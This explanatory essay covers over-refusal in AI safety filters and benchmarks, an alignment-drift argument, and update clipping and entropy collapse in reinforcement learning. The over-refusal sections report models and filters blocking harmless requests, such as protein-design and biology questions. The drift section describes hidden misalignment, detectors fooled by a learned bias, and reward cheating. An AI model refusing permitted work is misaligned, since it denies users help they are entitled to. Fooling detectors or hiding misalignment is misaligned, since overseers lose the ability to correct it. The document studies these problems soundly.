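Together, the sixty rules block 26 percent of harmless requests. No manager would approve a single rule that blocked that many, but each of the sixty seems to do little harm compared with the incident that prompted it. As in approval tests with a moving reference, each decision takes the rules already in place as its starting point.

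Sixty rules would block 30 percent if none of them overlapped. Real rules do overlap, and the total grows more slowly when a new rule mostly blocks requests that older rules already block.

Now suppose the company adds one rule per period but also retires 5 percent of the existing ones. The number of rules settles at 20, where the company adds and retires one rule each period, and together these rules block 9.5 percent of harmless requests. Retirement is a restoring force because the company retires more rules when it has more of them.

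The hard part is deciding which rules to retire, because an absence of incidents can mean either that a rule is preventing real harm or that nobody needs it any more. To find out which, someone has to examine what the rule blocks, or switch it off for a small sample of requests and see what happens.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, in ten categories, that share words or phrasing with dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also includes unsafe counterparts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts.

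For a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. These are the percentages of harmless prompts that the models refused in writing:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
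|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer separates these models, but OR-Bench-Hard (a difficult subset of OR-Bench) and the newer FalseReject still do. A higher refusal rate on a newer test than on an older one doesn't mean that refusals have become more common, because researchers built the newer tests to be harder.

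The table also leaves out Anthropic's filter, a classifier that can block a prompt before the model finishes its answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of the prompts in writing, the lowest share of the six models, but the classifier blocked another 17.4 percent. Across all the test sets, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model refused 790, so testing only the model would miss about half of the refusals that users encounter.

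New kinds of input can bring back refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn conversations, including a language lesson in which a model follows the earlier instructions and then refuses a safe one. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of the harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 percent. Average refusals fell for every model when the researchers also described the recording's background in writing, so the models had been making poor use of the context in the audio.

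A model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with published weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 percent of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16 percent of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7 percent and complied with 11.7 percent. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier OR-Bench finding that, across 32 models, safer models refused more harmless prompts. The two results may differ because several models in the newer study hardly ever comply with harmful prompts, which leaves little variation in compliance to correlate with refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B's scores show that a model can block nearly all the harmful requests in such a test without refusing many harmless ones.

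### The same prompts, one version later

Researchers have to send the same prompts to successive versions of a model to find out whether refusals accumulate, and the results vary with the prompts. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models took on a persona and then did tasks such as judging whether a text was offensive. False refusals fell steeply from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama 3 and almost vanished in later Llama 3 models, but persisted in newer versions of Google's Gemma. Al Hasan and Biswas tested nearby Llama versions on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, and found that refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly.

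Weidener and colleagues found the clearest one-sided change. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design questions. The questions in each set share a task but differ in target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. They asked each question five times. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three answers changed from help to refusal and three changed the other way, which looks like chance. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 answers changed from help to refusal and one changed from refusal to help. Opus 4.7 refused 23 questions that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about harmless human proteins, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused.

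Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening did not improve detection of dangerous requests. But Opus 4.6 already refused every question in the most dangerous group, so their test could not show an improvement there. A stricter filter may also have helped against disguised requests, which they didn't test.

Across later versions of Anthropic's models, the share of prompts that the model refused or a filter blocked rose in some cases and fell in others. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate text-based environments, and nearly all the refusals it recorded came with a notice about restricted cyber content. *EnigmaForge* (2026) uses puzzles whose question is hidden in a story. The table gives the share for each version.

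| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Judging offensiveness as a persona | Llama 2 13B: 87.4% | Llama 3 8B: 23.5% |
| Harmless ToxiGen prompts | Llama 2 7B: 6.6% | Llama 3.1 8B: 8.6% |
| Protein design, harmless targets | Opus 4.6: 33.3% | Opus 4.7: 76.6% |
| *GlobeBench* | Fable 5: 80.2% | Fable 5.1: 40.9% |
| *GlobeBench* | Opus 5: 64.0% | Opus 5.5: 41.4% |
| *EnigmaForge* | Fable 5: 34.3% | Fable 5.1: 97.5% |

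The filter blocked Fable 5.1 half as often as Fable 5 on one test and almost three times as often on the other. On the 14 puzzle attempts that got through, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1, so a ranking that counts blocked attempts as wrong answers would badly underrate it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. That agrees with the *GlobeBench* result, but evidently didn't hold for every kind of text.

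Some new refusals have no obvious connection to danger. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure gain and a gamble. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, but Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In one task, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure gain came first.

Refusals can also disappear where many people would want them. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to score the reliability of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score one such statement in all 15 runs, but the researchers saw no refusals from Opus 4.5 or 4.6. GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 of 20 times, and its successor never did. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found substantially fewer default refusals in newer GPT and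 Claude models than in their predecessors.

So refusals have risen and fallen instead of growing steadily. They can jump when a company introduces a filter for a new risk, and fall when the company revises it. Fable 5's biology filter went through both stages within two months. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) reported that the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases. Anthropic loosened the filter on August 7. It has also withdrawn at least one restriction altogether, by allowing Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The sixty-rule model describes the step from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 well, but its assumption that nobody ever retires a rule is wrong for Anthropic.

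### Choosing a threshold from two costs

An uneven filter can be the right choice. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request, R the cost of refusing a harmless one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Answering has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{R}{R+H}.$$

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, the filter should block requests that are more than 50 percent likely to be harmful. If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the filter should block a request that is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

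In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 9,000 have a 0.1 percent probability of harm, 900 have a 2 percent probability and 100 have a 40 percent probability. A filter with a threshold of 1 percent blocks the last two groups. It stops 58 harmful requests, misses 9 and blocks 942 harmless ones. If a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harmful request as a loss of 99, the total loss is 1,833. With a threshold of 50 percent, the filter would block nothing and miss all 67 harmful requests, for a total loss of 6,633. The 1 percent threshold, which reflects the unequal losses, is much better, even though 94 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

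Over the next 10,000 requests, the filter will on average block the same share of harmless ones, as long as the threshold, the weight given to each kind of error and the mix of requests stay the same. The asymmetry therefore causes a constant loss but no drift.

Drift begins if the company treats every miss as proof that the threshold was too high. Even at the right threshold, the filter lets through about nine harmful requests in every 10,000. If the company lowers the threshold by a tenth after each miss and never raises it, the threshold drops below 0.1 percent after 22 misses, and the filter then blocks every request. At that rate of misses, this would take fewer than 30,000 requests.

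A change in the harm an error would cause is a better reason to move the threshold. If a harmful answer from a more capable model would do ten times as much damage, the threshold should fall to about 0.1 percent. If attackers can get the same help from weaker models, another model that provides it adds little harm, and the threshold should rise. By that reasoning, the Amazon report was weak evidence for a stricter filter, because many other models could do the same thing.

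Anthropic defends its asymmetry in similar terms. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against people who try to trick the filter, since a minor trick may only unlock requests that were harmless anyway.

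Anthropic also tried to reduce what users lose when a request is refused. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model is supposed to answer instead, so the user loses only the difference between the two answers. A lower R justifies a lower threshold. But in the biomedical tests, the interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model on all 1,945 refused items, so the testers apparently got no substitute answers.

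### What reduces needless refusals

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic found this pattern in cyber tests of its coding tool, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A filter that distinguishes the two kinds of request more accurately can reduce both kinds of error.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. It then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses were exempt, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught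 harmful content but gave no figure for how much more it missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a looser filter. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

Developers can also train the model itself to treat a dangerous prompt and a similar but harmless one differently. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this method, called contrastive training, to over-refusal. The paper measures refusal by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot fulfill this request". Such lists can overcount or undercount refusals. When Jordan looked for typical opening phrases, GPT-5 mini seemed to refuse 32.8 percent of all prompts, but the judges counted 20.9 percent, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. Opus 5 seemed to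 refuse 7 percent but actually refused 11.5 percent, because it words its refusals more conversationally.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds the opposite pressure to training. On harmless prompts, the model's reward is the average of its scores for helpfulness and for not refusing. The judge that gives the second score distinguishes five levels, from a direct answer to a lecture that ends the conversation. This reward discourages needless refusals even if no user ever complains.

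OpenAI's earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. For GPT-5, developed in 2025, OpenAI's training scored the answer instead, so the model could respond to an ambiguous question with general information and leave out the dangerous details. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, too, an unhelpful answer has real downsides and is not automatically safe.

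A company could also cap false alarms across all its filters. If the cap is 5 percent of harmless requests and each rule independently blocks 0.5 percent, the company can have ten rules. An eleventh would bring the total to 5.4 percent, so the company would first have to narrow or retire an old rule, a decision it could otherwise put off indefinitely.

A single budget for all users can hide where refusals are concentrated. Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model handed over to its substitute on about 8 percent of tasks, most of them science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible. If 4 percent of sessions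 concern biology and the filter blocks them all, the average is only 4 percent, but separate budgets for each field would reveal that the model is useless for biology.

### A hypothesis about how models describe themselves

People who rate a model's answers during training may also notice one mistake more than its opposite. In *The Ratchet Effect: Asymmetric Self-Description in Alignment-Trained Language Models*, Warzecha (2026) proposes that raters punish models for claiming abilities or experiences, and that models therefore learn to deny abilities they have. If so, a prompt that encourages a model to deny things about itself should change its answers more than a prompt that permits it to claim them. Warzecha calls this imbalance the ratchet effect, a term that has a different meaning in economics.

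The evidence for this hypothesis is a small pilot. Warzecha tested two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama retrained to remove its restrictions. In the ordinary models, the push toward denial had 2.96 and 6.89 times the effect of the opposite push, above the threshold of 2 that Warzecha had set in advance. The retrained model showed no such pattern. The comparison is useful because both versions come from the same Llama model, but retraining may have changed much besides the model's self-description. The pilot also compares prompts at one moment, so it can't show that denials accumulate as training continues.

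### Faults that pass every test

Over-refusal is easy to find once someone looks for it, but every test a developer has may miss some other faults, in which case testing can't remove them.

Suppose a company builds each generation of its models from the previous one, and in every generation 2 percent of the sound models acquire a fault that no test can find. If the fault never goes away, the share of faulty models after n generations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33 percent after 20 generations, even though the test results look perfect throughout.

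If a share r of the faulty models also loses the fault in each generation, the total levels off at

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+r}.$$

With r at 6 percent, it reaches about 20 percent after 20 generations and settles at 25 percent. With r at 18 percent, it settles at 10 percent.

Two tests that each catch half of all new faults can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the company replaces every faulty model it catches with a sound one. If each faulty model has a fresh 50 percent chance of being caught in every generation, those that slip through settle at about 2 percent of all models. If the test instead always catches one of two equally common types of new fault and never catches the other, models with the undetectable type reach 18 percent after 20 generations and keep increasing. A developer who knows only that a test catches half of the faults in a trial can't tell which outcome to expect.

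### The alignment-drift argument

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, apply this idea to AI systems that change repeatedly through further training or a growing memory. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They hypothesize that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour, as long as they use the same imperfect tests.

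The essay compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Fast molecules in the pot and slow ones in the room are a very specific arrangement. Random motion spreads the heat out until the pot is as cold as the room, increasing the disorder that physicists call entropy. An aligned system is also in a specific state, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Selection may be limited in a similar way, because language models trained too long against a fixed measure of quality learn to exploit its flaws. Researchers therefore stop training early.

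Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own analogy. Developers correct any misalignment they notice, so a system can only drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific state. They therefore need a reason why systems would drift in that direction. They suggest that there may be many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. This would cause drift only if small changes could also lead from alignment to hidden misalignment without hurting performance, and if training tended to end up in the larger set of states. They know of no experiments that have tested these claims.

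They also simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. Developers replace the misaligned agents they catch with aligned ones whose traits are drawn from the current population. Agents that drift quickly tend to disappear early, so the survivors drift more and more slowly. The aligned share falls by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. If each doubling lowers the share by 3 percentage points, it falls 30 points between step 10 and step 10,240, far less than it would at a constant 2 percent per step. But when few of the original agents are stable, much more hidden misalignment builds up before the drift slows.

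Their other simulation contains a one-sided clip. A detector reports how aligned a model is, and its reading can't exceed 1:

$$\text{reading}=\min\bigl(1,\ (a+b)\,\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Here a is the model's true alignment, b is a bias that makes it look more aligned, and ε is random noise that averages 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfectly aligned model with no bias gets an average reading of only 0.96, because the cap removes the upward errors and leaves the downward ones. A bias of 0.2 raises the average to 0.998. Training for a high reading therefore increases the bias even when the model is already perfectly aligned. With that bias, true alignment can fall to 0.8 before the average reading returns to 0.96, so training does little to correct small random pushes toward misalignment.

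In that simulation, the drift stops if fooling the detector hurts the model's performance enough. For example, a lie detector might rely on the same internal patterns that a model needs to write good code. A change that fools the detector would then also make the model worse at coding, so training would counteract the bias. One reader of the essay argued that developers should look for detectors like this, because they would be useful even if nobody fully understood how the model works.

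The evidence from real models is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data removed a model's safety training, and research in which training against lie detectors made them less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training for honesty or harmlessness, and its visible reasoning appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues also trained two models on ordinary instructions, then gave them choices between obeying the law and protecting themselves. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents but might fit more capable ones better.

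Readers of the essay disagreed about what counts as drift. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog called drift the default for any such system, but offered no data. Another reader expected damage to a model's safety training would mostly return the model to its behaviour before that training, which might be incoherent without serving any hidden goal. If a model learned to cheat because its training rewarded finished tasks, that reader would call the cheating an ordinary result of the reward. A third thought misalignment grows with a model's capabilities, not with the amount of further training. If so, the number of generations would predict the risk poorly, and a company that stopped retraining its models but kept building larger ones would gain little safety.

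## Update limits that narrow a language model's choices, 2017 to 2026

Developers also limit how far each batch of answers may change a language model during reinforcement learning. Most use a rule from PPO (proximal policy optimization), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the rule and compares each answer's score with the average of its group. The rule normally lets a token's probability rise or fall by the same percentage, yet it tends to narrow a model's choices, even when the rewards are random.

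### Which limit stops which token

Writing answers is slow, so training usually makes several updates from each batch. During these updates, the probability ratio r compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With A for the token's advantage, training tries to increase the average of

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr).$$

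PPO and GRPO normally set both values of ε to 0.2, so the bounds on r are 0.8 and 1.2. The formula takes the smaller of an unclipped score and a clipped one. When the clipped score is smaller, it no longer depends on r, so training has no reason to move that token any further. There are four cases outside the bounds:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped score | Clipped score | Smaller score | Effect on the token |
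|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Clipped | Training stops raising it |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Unclipped | Training still raises it |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | Clipped | Training stops lowering it |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | Unclipped | Training still lowers it |

The upper limit therefore acts only on rewarded tokens and the lower limit only on penalized ones. In the second and fourth cases, the token's probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because an update to another token also changed it, and training can still correct it.

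The rule limits how fast probabilities can change. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and several universities, gives the example of a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01, which reaches its ceiling at 0.012, and another with a probability of 0.9, whose ceiling of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be. Any token that starts above 0.83 has a ceiling above 1, so it can rise to certainty within one batch.

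The updated policy becomes the reference for the next batch, so the rare token's probability may rise by another 20 percent. If it rose by the full 20 percent every time, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to above 0.5.

The lower limit also rarely restricts common tokens. It would let the probability of the token at 0.9 fall to 0.72, but few updates are that large. A change in the network's internal score that lowers one token's probability from 0.01 to the limit of 0.008 would lower another's from 0.9 only to about 0.88.

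Measurements show that the limits mostly affect low-probability tokens. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, counted clipped tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most had low probabilities. In ByteDance's runs, tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found that tokens with very high or very low ratios tend to be improbable.

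### What happens to entropy

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. If training raises the rare token to 0.12, the entropy rises to 0.53. If training lowers it to 0.08, the entropy falls to 0.40. Hao and colleagues sort all updates in this way, by whether the token is common or rare and whether training rewards or penalizes it:

| Update | Entropy | Limit that can stop it |
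|---|---|---|
| Reward a common token | Falls | Upper, but it seldom or never binds |
| Reward a rare token | Rises | Upper |
| Penalize a rare token | Falls | Lower |
| Penalize a common token | Rises | Lower, but it seldom binds |

The upper limit mostly blocks updates that would have raised entropy, so entropy ends up lower than it would be without the limit. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it mostly blocks updates that would have reduced entropy. Whether the two effects cancel depends on how often each limit applies and how much of the update it removes.

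With limits of 20 percent in each direction, a token that hits the upper limit in one batch and the lower limit in the next ends up 4 percent less likely than it started, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An upper limit of 25 percent would return it to its original probability, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

### Entropy collapse and a looser upper limit

The ByteDance team first trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with ordinary GRPO. It scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same starting model. Entropy fell quickly, and the answers within some groups became almost identical, a problem called entropy collapse. This slows learning directly, because when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

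*CE-GPPO* (2025) reports a GRPO run in which entropy settled at about 0.06. If that figure is in nats, the usual unit in this field, it equals about 0.09 bits per token, close to the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%.

The remedy in *DAPO*, called clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, and can pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it could let training push rare tokens toward zero faster. With clip-higher, entropy stayed up and the answers became more varied.

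Clip-higher was one of several changes that raised the score. Excluding answers that had been cut off for length from training raised it from 30 to 36, and adding clip-higher raised it to 38. Three further changes brought it to 50. The last of these, which replaced questions that the model always or never got right, added 8 of those 12 points.

Clip-higher added 2 of the 20 points. That figure may understate its value, since the later changes might have helped less if entropy had already collapsed. It may also overstate its value, because the comparison gives only one score per change and repeated training runs can differ by 2 points.

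ByteDance also removed a restoring force from the original version of GRPO, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the frozen model it started from. The team did this because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The clip remained, but it measures change from a reference that moves with every batch. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every token stayed within bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, one batch could reduce entropy by at most 20 percent. Ten batches could still remove 89 percent of it.

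Many developers adopted clip-higher. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, found that it helped retain entropy. But *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) criticizes such methods for adjusting the threshold without systematically explaining how the threshold controls entropy.

### Splitting the change in entropy into three parts

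Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the change in entropy from one small update into a part caused by the rewards and a part caused by each limit.

The surprise of a token with probability π is −log π, which is large for rare tokens. Entropy H is the average surprise, so a token's excess surprise is s = −log π − H. Let p be the probability that a token drawn from the current policy is already below the lower bound, and q the probability that it is above the upper one. For a simplified training method called natural policy gradient, the change in entropy is approximately proportional to

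$$E[A\,s]\;+\;p\,E\bigl[(-A)_+\,s \mid \text{below}\bigr]\;-\;q\,E\bigl[(A)_+\,s \mid \text{above}\bigr].$$

The first term is the effect the rewards would have with no limit on updates. It is negative when most tokens with positive advantages are common. The second term comes from clip-low and the third from clip-high. These two terms resemble the clipping identity, except that they also weight each cut by how surprising the token is.

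If the rewards are random and symmetric, the advantage is independent of the token, so the first term disappears, but the other two can still change the entropy. Park and colleagues also derive a version for ordinary policy gradient, which weights the tokens differently but leads to the same conclusion.

Clip-high lowers entropy if the tokens it stops are more surprising than average. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, but Park and colleagues prove it for the case where one token holds nearly all of the probability.

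Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.80 bits, so the excess surprise (surprise minus entropy) is −0.65 bits for the dominant token and +5.84 bits for each rare one. If the model chooses the dominant token and training penalizes it slightly, its probability might fall to 0.88. The other ten then share 0.12 instead of 0.10, so each rises by 20 percent and reaches the upper limit, while the dominant token falls by only 2 percent and stays well within the limits. The upper limit then blocks later updates from the same batch that would reward any of the ten. Conversely, a small reward for the dominant token can push all ten below the lower limit at once.

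Every clipped token is therefore rare and has positive excess surprise, so the clip-low term is positive and the clip-high term is negative.

This situation is common in language models because the next token is often nearly certain. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics and found that one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. In Llama3-70B, before any such training, the share was between 66 and 82 percent, depending on the test.

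The proof itself needs a stronger condition, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens means that the dominant token must have a probability of almost 99 percent. In Qwen2.5-3B, 63 percent of positions met a threshold of 0.99 before training, and 86 percent did afterwards. The proof therefore leaves out a substantial minority of positions, including many of those where the model is most undecided. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the limits may well work the same way at many of these positions. Only experiments can confirm this.

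If all tokens are about equally likely, they are about equally surprising, so it makes no difference to entropy which ones the limits stop. To test this, Park and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5-1.5B network random weights, which made its choices almost uniform, and trained it on random rewards. The usual limits clipped almost nothing, so they tightened both to 0.02. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by less than 0.0001. The result fits the theory but is fairly weak evidence for it, because entropy is at its maximum when all choices are equally likely, and near a maximum small changes in the probabilities hardly affect it.

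### Coin-toss rewards and a matched test

Random rewards isolate the effect of the limits. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each answer's reward set by a coin toss, so there was nothing to learn. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell. The same happened with other kinds of random reward and with Llama and OLMo models, though the team used limits of 0.1 for OLMo. Some researchers have reported higher accuracy after training with random rewards, but that finding is disputed.

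The theory covers simplified training methods with a separate adjustable number for every token in every context. Real networks share parameters between contexts and are trained with AdamW, an optimizer whose state depends on past gradients. Park and colleagues therefore ran a matched test on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards. They made one update, then made four copies of the model, optimizer state, data and random seed. The second update had no limits in one copy, only the lower limit in another, only the upper limit in a third, and both in the fourth. They measured the entropy of all four copies on the same text.

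| | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the lower limit on entropy | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Effect of the upper limit on entropy | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

The figures are averages over 18 starting points, with about 397,000 tokens in total. Because the four copies differ only in their limits, comparing them gives the most direct evidence that the limits themselves change entropy, and that it changes in the predicted directions in real training.

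Both limits together lower entropy by about 0.0009 in one update. The team's training runs make 16 updates per batch, so at a constant rate entropy would fall by more than 5 over 360 batches. Typical models start with far less entropy. In the runs by Petrenko and colleagues, for instance, it was between about 0.14 and 0.5. So the decrease per update has to shrink as entropy falls, or something else has to offset it. The test also covers only the second update of a batch, when the ratios have had little time to change, so the limits may well take effect more often in later updates.

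### Does removing the upper limit help?

Park and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and removed one limit at a time. They ran each version three times and tested it on four sets of problems. The first measure, pass@32, is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers is right, and the second is the average accuracy of the 32 answers. The values after ± are standard deviations between runs.

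| Version | Average pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but its average accuracy hardly improved. Greater variety should have this effect, because extra attempts help only if the answers differ, and a model that tries several approaches may find a rare one that works.

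With three runs per version, the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Removing the upper limit gained 5 points, about 2.3 times the standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in twelve. Most of the gain comes from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@32 fell slightly and the spread between runs grew from 1.2 to 11.3 points, so at least one run without the upper limit must have scored much lower than the others. The loss from removing the lower limit is about as large as its standard error.

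The team also tried 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Adjusting the limits mostly gave gradual control over entropy. However, entropy stayed under control with a lower limit of 0.15 but exploded with 0.1 at all three settings of the upper limit. Someone tuning these limits in small steps could cross that point without warning.

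### How much of the collapse comes from the reward

Entropy would often fall even without update limits. If a model already tends to give right answers, training rewards its common tokens more often than its rare ones, which makes the common tokens more common still. Some researchers regard the loss of entropy as a trade-off for better performance.

Park and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one. With random rewards, entropy rose, as the theory predicts. It fell under the same settings with real rewards, because they lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it.

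Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, a method that makes one update per batch. All ratios are 1 when that update is made, so no limit on them can take effect. The researchers trained Qwen-3-32B to complete tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the model operates by writing code. At the best checkpoint, entropy had fallen by 57 percent under GRPO and 36 percent under RLOO, which suggests that more than half of the collapse would have happened without clipping. With the smaller Qwen-3-8B, however, entropy fell by 64 percent under GRPO and rose by 4 percent under RLOO.

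The limits explain only part of these differences, because GRPO also updates repeatedly on the same answers, which speeds up the collapse by itself. The order reversed with the older Qwen 2.5 32B, whose entropy collapsed rapidly under RLOO but not under GRPO or a closely related method. The share of the collapse that comes from the reward therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

The mix of rewards and penalties also affects entropy. When Hao and colleagues trained one model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones, entropy collapsed quickly in the first and stayed high in the second. Most tokens in any answer are common, so rewarding a whole answer mainly strengthens common choices, and penalizing it mainly weakens them.

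### Rounding that changes the limits

Software can accidentally make equal limits act unequally. Petrenko and colleagues found that a widely used training library rounded log probabilities to 16 bits before computing the ratio. As a result, the upper limit clipped too many tokens and the lower limit too few, which is the opposite of clip-higher's effect.

They explain it with a proof that rounding makes the ratio too high on average. The effect is real but very small. For a token with probability 0.01, their formula gives an average error below 0.01 percent.

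The spacing of the rounded numbers probably matters more. Near the logarithm of that token's probability, −4.6, neighbouring 16-bit values are 1/32 apart, so any difference between two of them is a multiple of 1/32. An upper limit of 1.28 corresponds to a difference of 0.247, just below the multiple 0.25. The software therefore computes a true ratio of 1.27 as 1.284 about two times in three, and stops raising the token's probability too early. A lower limit of 0.8 corresponds to −0.223, just below the multiple −0.219. About two times in three, the software computes a true ratio of 0.795 as 0.804 and lets the probability fall further.

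Rounding changed the outcome for fewer than one token in a thousand. Yet when Petrenko and colleagues removed it and also switched to a more precise 16-bit format for training, entropy under DAPO rose rapidly instead of collapsing. The new format also improves other calculations, so the clip can't account for all of the collapse. But as with the rounding fault that Qiu and Yao traced in GPT-2, part of the cause was in the arithmetic, while people had been looking for it in the algorithm. Some of the entropy collapse reported earlier may have had the same cause.

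### Limits that respond to drift

Clip-higher raises the upper limit on updates but keeps it fixed, so it still pushes entropy in one direction. Entropy falls if the limit is too tight and may keep rising if it is too loose. An adaptive limit can counter this drift because it adjusts as entropy changes.

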